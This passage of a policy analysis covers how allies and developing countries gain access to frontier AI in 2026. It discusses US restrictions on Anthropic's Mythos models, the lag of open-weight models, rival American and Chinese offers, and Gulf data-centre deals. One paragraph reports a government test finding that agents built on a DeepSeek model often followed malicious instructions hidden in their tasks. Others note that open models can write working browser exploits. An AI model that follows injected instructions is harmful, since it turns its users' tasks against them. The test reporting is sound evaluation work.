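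At the end of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, could join the programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The June order came less than two weeks later. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA was among those cut off, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version.

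American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Australian government agencies were still waiting for it in early July, according to Information Age. Leicht had argued in the interview that the original shutdown did not breach access parity, because Americans had lost the models too. But the staged return of Mythos 5 favoured Americans, at the level where parity is hardest to negotiate.

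ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, about three months after the original offer. It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Techzine reported that ENISA could use Mythos only for defence and did not have the latest version, Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute reportedly did not have Mythos 5.1 either, so its early start had not secured continuing access. NATO had joined Anthropic's programme, which by then included about 200 organisations.

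Allied governments thus got real help, but mostly through one company's programme, which Washington could interrupt. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes before they lead to another cut-off. It argues that existing export-control bodies are too slow for AI because they have many members and decide by consensus.

By November, governments had begun to agree on some other parts of a shelter. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Britain, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is an EU member.

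States had made less progress on shared warning. The Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November, lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six in the Canadian announcement. They supported early-warning systems and better reporting of serious incidents, but promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The US government did not sign, and an alert system without American intelligence agencies would miss much of what allies most need to know.

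### A guarantee that uses scarce computing power every day

A nuclear guarantee costs the protector relatively little until there is a war. Troops abroad and joint exercises are expensive, but the United States would keep most of its warheads anyway, and the same missile can help deter attacks on both Germany and Japan. AI protection is harder to share among allies, because a chip that is checking German software cannot check Japanese software at the same time.

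Anthropic charged participants in its programme $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that Mythos Preview read and $125 for every million it wrote. An agency that used it to read 10 billion tokens and write 1 billion would pay $375,000. A rich country's ministry could easily afford that. But when chips are short, the developer may have to turn some customers away, however much they offer. Leicht expects the US government to favour domestic buyers in that case, much as an earlier proposal would have given Americans first refusal on American chips.

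Leicht forecasts that a new model would go first to American security agencies, then to trusted American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then to customers who passed strict checks. Most others would get it only through limited products such as chatbots. Allies can reduce the shortage of computing power by hosting data centres, which is another reason for the exchange he proposes.

A country that relies on American AI every day would notice a delay or a missing version in peacetime, while it could still look for another supplier. West Germany could have discovered that the United States would not honour its guarantee only after a war had begun. The harm from ENISA's three-month wait depends on how quickly attackers reach the same level, and on how quickly cheaper models that Europe could use in its own defence do too.

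## Whether countries behind the frontier can stay close to it

A government that can't count on getting the newest American models might manage with models a few months behind them. Several companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that can do roughly what the best closed models did a few months earlier. As long as they keep doing so, an American refusal to sell would set a country back by only a few months. The country might then reasonably decide that neither submitting to the United States nor joining a coalition against it was worth the trouble.

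### Two ways to follow

The easier way to stay close is to download an open-weight model and run it on local chips. Engineers can train the model a little further on material such as Portuguese court rulings or notes from Kenyan clinics, and no foreign government can switch off the copy. But the download doesn't include everything the country would need to build the next model itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

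The largest open models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Storing the parameters alone, at one byte each, would fill the memory of about fifteen 192-gigabyte chips. One copy can serve many users, but a ministry that wanted Kimi K3 for thousands of officials would still need a data centre. Much smaller models are enough for some purposes. Mozilla describes East African farmers diagnosing diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone.

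The other way is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model thus learns from worked solutions that may have taken the original developer years of expensive experiments to make possible. It will tend to be good at the kinds of task the examples covered and may be weak at others.

### How far behind open models are

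The most recent measurement, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests, then finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

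Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared, so any such figure depends partly on when it is measured. The true lag behind the leading laboratories is probably larger, since Raschka could not count models they keep private.

Mozilla estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind the frontier. It based this on the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's own index gives an average lag of four months.

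The lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer, and the results vary more:

- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.
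- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, put the previous Zhipu model about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

A model that is only months behind can still perform much worse. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, which is training on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible explanation. That would make sense if the stronger models usually refuse to write attacks, because there would be few good examples to learn from. Open models in general did not stay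 this weak for long. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could.

Whether the gap is closing depends on which tests one uses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, because old tests become too easy to show differences between new models. In each era a closed laboratory jumped ahead and others copied the advance, taking half as long each time. But three eras provide only two comparisons, and a fourth era would presumably begin with another jump.

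In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would close on that date. Dborin had little confidence in the result because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months throughout. Raschka measured a lag of three months on 3 December.

### Why months can mislead

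If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a model that is *L* months behind is behind by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag gives a factor of 1.74 if the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. The same lag leaves a model much further behind when progress is faster.

| Lag | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
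|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Six months | 2.8 | 8 |
| Twelve months | 8 | 64 |

Suppose the best closed model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. A follower six months behind could manage tasks of nearly six hours if that length doubles every four months, but only two hours if it doubles every two. The gap wouldn't matter for many jobs. Mozilla found that both open and closed models could do tasks of under eight hours.

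The follower does worse if only the leader speeds up. Suppose both have been doubling every four months, so that a follower six months behind trails by a factor of 2.8. If the leader then starts doubling every two months and the follower's pace stays the same, after a year the leader is ahead by a factor of about 23, even though the lag has grown only from six months to nine.

### Whether companies will keep publishing their weights

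Moonshot and Zhipu both released stronger open models in the second half of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the closed frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been. This does not really support Leicht's claim in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Chinese firms seemed to be giving up on open release as models became more expensive to build. Openness has also won Chinese developers customers. ORF Middle East reports that their models handled over 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024. A developer with many users might still decide to charge them for its best model, and Beijing could order it to stop publishing its models.

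American open-weight releases give followers a partial fallback if they lose the Chinese models. Mozilla noted in September that a major US laboratory had returned to open weights, and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. But Ergo's lag was nearly twice Kimi's, so losing the Chinese models would put followers about three months further behind.

The US may slow the Chinese developers anyway. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them through such data centres outside China. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November report in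 The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

That would hurt followers even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose each Moonshot model is two months behind the frontier when released, and a new one comes out every six months. The lag then grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. With a year between releases, it would reach 14 months and average eight. Other developers could fill some of the gap, but Chinese developers face the same rule. It is too early to say how strictly Washington will apply the rule.

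### Chips or better methods

The best new evidence that followers can stay close to the frontier comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains in capability than extra compute had. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

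That is less than outsiders had assumed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. If frontier training runs had grown fourfold a year since then, they would have passed 10^27 by 2026. A national cluster may therefore go out of date more slowly than that growth rate implies, although the figure covers only one company and leaves out some of its models.

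Several middle powers could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations. Roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips could finish one in about three months, running at 40% of their rated speed. Japan's Noetra plans to have nearly that many chips, and South Korea has been promised eight times as many.

Countries behind the frontier would also need to know how to use their chips. Before a final training run, a laboratory has to try many ideas that fail, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and most of the capacity so far is American.

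Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. If those methods spread freely, a follower with a sixth of the leader's compute would be only about a year behind. If the leader kept them secret, a follower with just as many chips could still be behind. Kaplan's evidence is therefore encouraging for followers only to the extent that American laboratories fail to keep their methods secret. The short lags suggest that they have mostly failed so far, but they now have more reason to guard them.

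### Following a frontier that is out of sight

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that "fast follower" can mean two things. One is a laboratory that does all its own research but is four months slower than the Americans. It has to spend almost as much as they do, and it never has the best product to sell. The other saves money by studying what the leaders have released, copying some of it and perhaps distilling it. This works only while followers can see and use the frontier models.

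American developers have a strong commercial motive to restrict access to their models. In *Cut Off*, Leicht points out that a developer whose models others can distil within six months has only that long to recover its research costs. This is a reason for the staged access he forecasts, on top of any restrictions from Washington. A follower would still learn something from published papers and from researchers who change jobs, but it would have to rediscover more for itself.

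Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* nevertheless recommends that middle powers jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The model would be meant to keep the market competitive, so it could succeed even if most customers bought something better. Leicht doubts that Washington would tolerate it, because a dependable open model four months behind the frontier would give everyone dangerous capabilities on a fixed schedule and undercut some of America's most valuable companies. He also thinks it would not help a country that fears what the leader could do with a four-month head start. Such a country would need a model at the frontier itself, which is why he proposes his $500 billion joint project.

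The head start could also grow if AI speeds up AI research, as Segal describes. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most of this research, the leader's advantage can only grow. That claim is too strong, since followers could still steal or copy methods and the leader might run short of chips, but AI-driven research is still the most serious threat to the followers' position. The lags measured so far come from a period when people still did much of the research, so they may be a poor guide to the lags once AI does most of it.

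How much a lag matters depends largely on the opponent, as in Leicht's example of a bank attacked by hackers. A hospital in Lisbon mostly has to worry about criminals, who can download the same open models it can, and those models are capable enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI got GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using patches that had not yet reached users. The hospital might keep up with criminals if it used the same model and installed updates promptly, but it probably would not keep up with a state that had access to the newest closed models.

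Even against criminals, a follower misses the head start of early access. American companies in Anthropic's programme had about five months to repair their software before a comparable open model appeared. Countries that relied on open models got the tool for finding flaws in their software at the same time as the attackers.

Many buyers have no such opponent. Munga (2026) finds in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency. Mozilla reports that in September an open model scored two points below Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30% of the list price. Leicht replies that falling costs make last year's capability cheap while the newest models keep getting more expensive. He is right about the newest models, but a buyer such as a maize farmer may never need one.

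### What foreign-policy experts expect

Experts are split on whether the ability to build frontier AI models will spread. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey with 362 responses. In it, 46% expected only two or three actors to have this ability by 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Most leaned clearly one way, with only 10% near the middle of the scale.

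The small majority for diffusion depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, while about 57% of those between 35 and 64 did. The sample is also weak evidence of opinion outside North America. The council recruited from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and 84% of respondents who gave a location were in North America. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1%. The survey closed on 16 June, four days after Washington's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so most answers probably came too early to reflect it.

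The question was also demanding, because a country could stay six months behind indefinitely by using other people's models without ever being able to build a frontier model itself.

### Planning for four possible worlds

Nobody knows how large the gap will be, so a government needs a policy that would not be ruinous if it guessed wrong. Winter-Levy describes four possible worlds based on the speed of progress and the frontier premium: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

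In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, laboratories learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington can then ration the best systems and has a reason to do so. The advice for a country in this world is to hold something the AI supply chain needs, or to find some other interdependence that would make Washington reluctant to cut it off. An open model would be little help because it would keep falling further behind the frontier.

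The other combinations of speed and premium call for different priorities. If the premium is small, access matters less and a country gains most from using AI well. Its schools, ministries and employers would be under pressure to change quickly if progress is fast, but would have time to experiment if it is slow. If the premium is large but progress is slow, exclusion would still do harm, but a domestic fallback would stay useful for longer and the country would have more time to negotiate access.

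The world could also move from one of these conditions to another. Late 2026 has features of several, with fast progress, cheap open models only months behind, and the first American attempts at rationing. Winter-Levy thinks controlling a supply-chain chokepoint would be valuable in almost every future, and otherwise recommends keeping options open, gathering information and hedging against the most dangerous outcomes. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because an industry like Taiwan's chipmaking takes decades to build.

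That advice is useful for the Netherlands or Japan, but Kenya and Chile have no comparable chokepoint and little prospect of acquiring one. They can download Chinese models for now, but they also need chips and data centres to run them, and their position will depend on whether anyone besides the United States can supply those.

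## Whether there is a second supplier: American and Chinese offers since 2023

A country can bargain over the terms of American AI only while it has an acceptable alternative. Egypt lost most of its bargaining power over the Aswan dam when only one lender remained. For most countries today, China is the only possible second supplier of AI. A ministry in Nairobi would need a model, chips, a data centre and probably a loan to run its tax system on AI without American help.

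### What Washington has offered

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world into three groups that commentators called tiers. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, could get advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Each of the more than 100 remaining countries had an allowance of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100-class chips until the end of 2027. A government could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls, and companies that met strict security standards could buy many more. The middle tier included even close American partners such as Poland, Portugal, Israel and Singapore.

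The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. It complained that the rule had insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

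President Trump's executive order of July 2025 shifted American policy from rationing AI exports to encouraging them. It directed officials to promote "full-stack" packages, in which a group of American companies supplies everything from chips to finished applications. In a notice, the International Trade Administration promised chosen packages priority access to federal financing. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 packages, which it calls a "menu" for foreign buyers. From 30 November companies could also apply to put together a package for a particular deal, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

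The diplomatic part of the offer is Pax Silica. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain joined the United States in launching it on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). It had 25 signatories by autumn 2026. In June, a looser group of 35 governments signed an "AI Opportunity Statement", which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

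| American measure | What a partner receives | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | A chip allowance that depends on its tier | Meet security rules; sign an agreement to get more |
| AI exports programme, July 2025 | Ready-made packages, perhaps with federal financing | Buy American and follow US export controls |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Shared investment opportunities and joint projects | Coordinate export controls, though this is not binding |
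| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | A stated "common purpose" with the United States | Favour growth over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | A place in the working groups | Help to stop unauthorised transfers of AI technology |

None of these measures guarantees a partner any chips. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but in the same week that it signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed it with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk that chips would be diverted. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five. That same month, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promised Qatar, which also signed the declaration, exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

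The new licence requirement exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report what they are doing. Amazon could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company could. Brazil would still get computing power, but it would have to rent more of it from American companies, the dependence that sovereign AI programmes are supposed to reduce.

The money on offer is also modest so far. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that a proposed $250 million fund has no clear source of financing. Even if financed, it would cover one-fortieth of a single $10 billion data-centre project planned in Kazakhstan. Federal help under the exports programme is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026). Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late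 to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If it did only that, it would give wealthy buyers a government endorsement of their purchases and do little for poorer ones.

Hosting American projects can also be unpopular. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

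### What Beijing has offered

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. The initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using technological monopolies or exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. These principles appeal to governments that fear being cut off by the United States. Their adoption would also suit China, the main target of American controls.

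At first, the practical help was mostly training. In September 2024 China promised to hold ten AI workshops and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The officials who attend may find them useful, but ten workshops and seminars cannot do much for more than a hundred countries.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a permanent body for AI cooperation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China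 had become the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation was still preparing for full operation.

WAICO will have a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. Its priorities are training, matching countries that need AI with organisations that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. Any state may join. Members can keep using American technology, but the stated priorities do not include a fixed amount of money or computing power for them. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will be plural or will mostly spread Chinese standards.

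Chinese companies have made the country's most useful contribution so far by publishing the weights of models only months behind the best American ones. Xi has promoted these models as an alternative for countries that cannot afford or obtain the leading closed systems. But Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to some of China's best models, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026).

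Chinese companies also build data centres abroad. Senegal moved its government's data into a centre built with a Chinese loan and equipment from Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips. Kenya signed a deal worth about $170 million in 2019 that included a Huawei data centre. Such centres are good for storing records and running ordinary software, but running large AI models for a whole government takes many specialised chips, and China has struggled to make enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, an American export-control official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026.

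Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to customers in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand, but had not completed a sale. Two months earlier, Washington had warned that using Huawei's AI chips might violate American export controls. A Malaysian deputy minister then announced that her country would install 3,000 of them, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. Malaysia evidently thought a few thousand Chinese chips were not worth a dispute with the United States, which supplied nearly all its other AI chips.

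### The August 2026 letter

Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) revealed on 14 August the State Department's draft letter against joining rival initiatives, addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft had no date and did not name China. The State Department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents.

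Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) described the draft letter as still unsent on 7 September, and no later report that it was sent has come to light. There are therefore no known formal replies from the 35 governments, although news coverage often treated the draft as an ultimatum that Washington had already delivered. China's embassy in Washington responded to the press reports and told the United States to stop sowing discord by asking countries to choose sides.

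The draft was also vague. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) reports criticism that the draft set no deadline and did not explain what would count as a conflicting commitment or what would happen to a country that refused to choose.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica, which it joined on 25 June, and WAICO, which it joined three weeks later. In late August Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, reportedly told officials in Astana that he was concerned about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The report comes from the regional news site Cronos.Asia, as cited by Azattyq Asia, and the officials' answer is not public. Soon afterwards, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told China's state news agency that Kazakhstan's approach to fair access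 was in line with China's, and praised WAICO.

Kazakhstan still belonged to both America's Pax Silica and China's WAICO on 22 October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. This is only weak evidence that a country can resist American pressure, because Washington had announced no penalty for staying in WAICO. Washington also wants Kazakhstan's minerals for the supply chains that Pax Silica is meant to secure, so expelling Kazakhstan would undermine part of the initiative's purpose.

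Kazakhstan's hardware is much less evenly balanced than its diplomacy. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are adapted from models published by the American company Meta. An American developer plans to install 100,000 Nvidia processors at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town with large power stations. By number of chips, that is twice what the diffusion rule would have allowed the whole country by default. Kessler thought Huawei could produce at most 200,000 chips for all its customers in 2025, so China would have great difficulty replacing the Nvidia processors if Washington refused licences for the project.

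The United States could pressure Kazakhstan without expelling it from anything. AI chips need replacing every few years, and American officials could take longer to approve the next shipment.

### How the offers compare

| | American offer | Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality | The best models, when Washington permits their sale | A few months behind, but good enough for many uses |
| Price | Usually higher for the newest models | Usually lower, with free weights for buyers that have chips |
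| Conditions | Export controls, security checks and possibly a choice of sides | No formal exclusivity; Chinese technical standards may follow |
| Risk of withdrawal | Washington can stop hosted models and new chips | Published weights stay; new releases and hosted services may not |
| Financing | Priority access to federal finance, case by case | State loans for infrastructure, with no fixed amount for AI |

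Chinese models can cost much less than American ones. In late 2025 OpenAI charged $1.25 for every million tokens that GPT-5 read and $10 for every million it wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.28 and $0.42 for its V3.2 model. An insurance company whose system read a billion tokens a month and wrote 200 million would have paid OpenAI $3,250 a month or DeepSeek $364. Both sums are small compared with the salaries of the staff using the system, so a modest difference in quality could justify the higher price. The saving matters more to a start-up in Kampala with millions of free users.

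Chinese models also carry security and political risks. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's political claims more often. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Even so, a ministry would be wise to repeat such tests before giving a model access to its records. If a Chinese model's weights are published, the ministry can test and modify them itself, which it cannot do with a closed American model.

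China's advantage in financing is smaller than its reputation suggests. Researchers at Boston University have found that Chinese loans to Africa fell from more than $28 billion in 2016 to about $2 billion in 2024. AI data centres in poor countries would have to compete with railways and power stations for much less Chinese funding. Neither the United States nor China has yet provided the money that most poor countries would need.

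### What people use

Membership of a Chinese-led organisation is a poor guide to which products people in a country use. In a survey published by DataReportal in mid-2025, about 42% of internet users in Kenya, 41% in Malaysia and 40% in Brazil said they had used ChatGPT in the previous month. These rates were among the highest in the world, and all three countries later became founding members of WAICO. The survey left out people who are offline, so the share of Kenya's whole population using ChatGPT was lower.

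DeepSeek has done best in countries that American companies do not serve or serve badly. Microsoft, which competes with it, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, but only between 10% and 20% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Microsoft also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and attributed this to the chatbot being free and to partnerships with companies such as Huawei.

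Chatbot figures exclude much of the use of Chinese models, because a developer can download one and build it into a product without the customer knowing. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions were based on models from Meta and Google. A month later Singapore helped found Pax Silica. The developers of Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America led from Chile, built it on Meta's Llama.

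Chinese models' share of traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace, over 45%, is weak evidence of their use in developing countries. An OpenRouter study published in December 2025 found that customers in Africa accounted for about 0.5% of the marketplace's use and those in South America for about 1.2%, while nearly half came from North America. The share does show that developers free to choose often pick Chinese models, which helps explain Washington's alarm.

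The choice is narrower for computing power. Researchers at Oxford counted 87 AI data-centre hubs operated by American cloud companies worldwide in 2025, compared with 39 operated by Chinese ones, and few of either were in Africa or South America. Most of these hubs used Nvidia chips. A developer in Lagos can switch from an American to a Chinese model in an afternoon but may still be running it on American hardware.

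China is therefore a real second supplier of models, but for most countries it is not yet a second supplier of chips. A government can use Chinese models as leverage to limit what a single AI company charges it. If it loses its chip licences, those models will help only as long as its existing chips last.

### If the American margin grows

China can make up for a small gap in quality by adding other benefits. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to Indonesia and Chinese AI is worth 80. If Beijing adds cheap loans worth 15, Washington can demand concessions worth up to 5 before Indonesia does better by switching. If progress raised those values to 300 and 120, Washington could demand up to 165 despite the same loans. Beijing would have to offer subsidies of 180 a year to match the American product, and do so for dozens of countries.

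The United States would also have less reason to court other countries. The exports programme exists largely because American officials fear that other countries will adopt Chinese technology. If they feared this less, they would probably offer less federal financing and be less willing to overlook double membership. Countries that expect the American lead to grow therefore have a reason to sign long contracts soon, preferably ones that deliver chips early.

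A large American lead might not hurt every third country equally. A country that the United States had refused to supply would still want Chinese AI, even if it were much worse than American AI, but China would then be its only supplier and could ask for more in return. Kazakhstan could offer China or the United States minerals and a site beside large power stations, while Kenya has much less that either needs.

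## What the Gulf states have bought with capital, energy and land

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar can offer cheap energy, empty land, quick government approval and capital from sovereign wealth funds worth trillions of dollars. None of them makes advanced chips or a leading model, so their deals show how much American AI a country can get for money, electricity and land alone.

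### What American developers are short of

American AI companies have trouble finding sites where they can power their chips. In 2023, connecting a new power source to the American grid took an average of five years, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. Large transformers often take more than two years to arrive. A March 2026 Gallup survey, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), found that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area.

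*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would cost the owner about $540 million, while doubling the price of electricity would cost about $440 million. Most of the money goes on chips, which cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference.

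By their estimate, a typical project in the UAE takes 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve a data centre first. But the UAE is only two months faster than the United States, and in the model, an Emirati site is worth only 3.5% more than an American one, before counting the effects of war. The Gulf is attractive mainly as extra capacity for companies that want to build both at home and abroad.

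### How the UAE got its chips

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that China would get American technology through it. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. G42 also gave up its Chinese shareholdings, although another Abu Dhabi investment firm reportedly took over the fund that held them.

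In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, which committed to removing all its Chinese equipment, according to Beacon Global Strategies' *Building Data Centers in the Middle East*. In this first deal the money went from the United States to the UAE, and in return G42 gave up its freedom to buy from China.

The much larger deal came in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a planned 5-gigawatt, 10-square-mile campus of data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The computing power is reserved for the big American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments would tighten checks on customers. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

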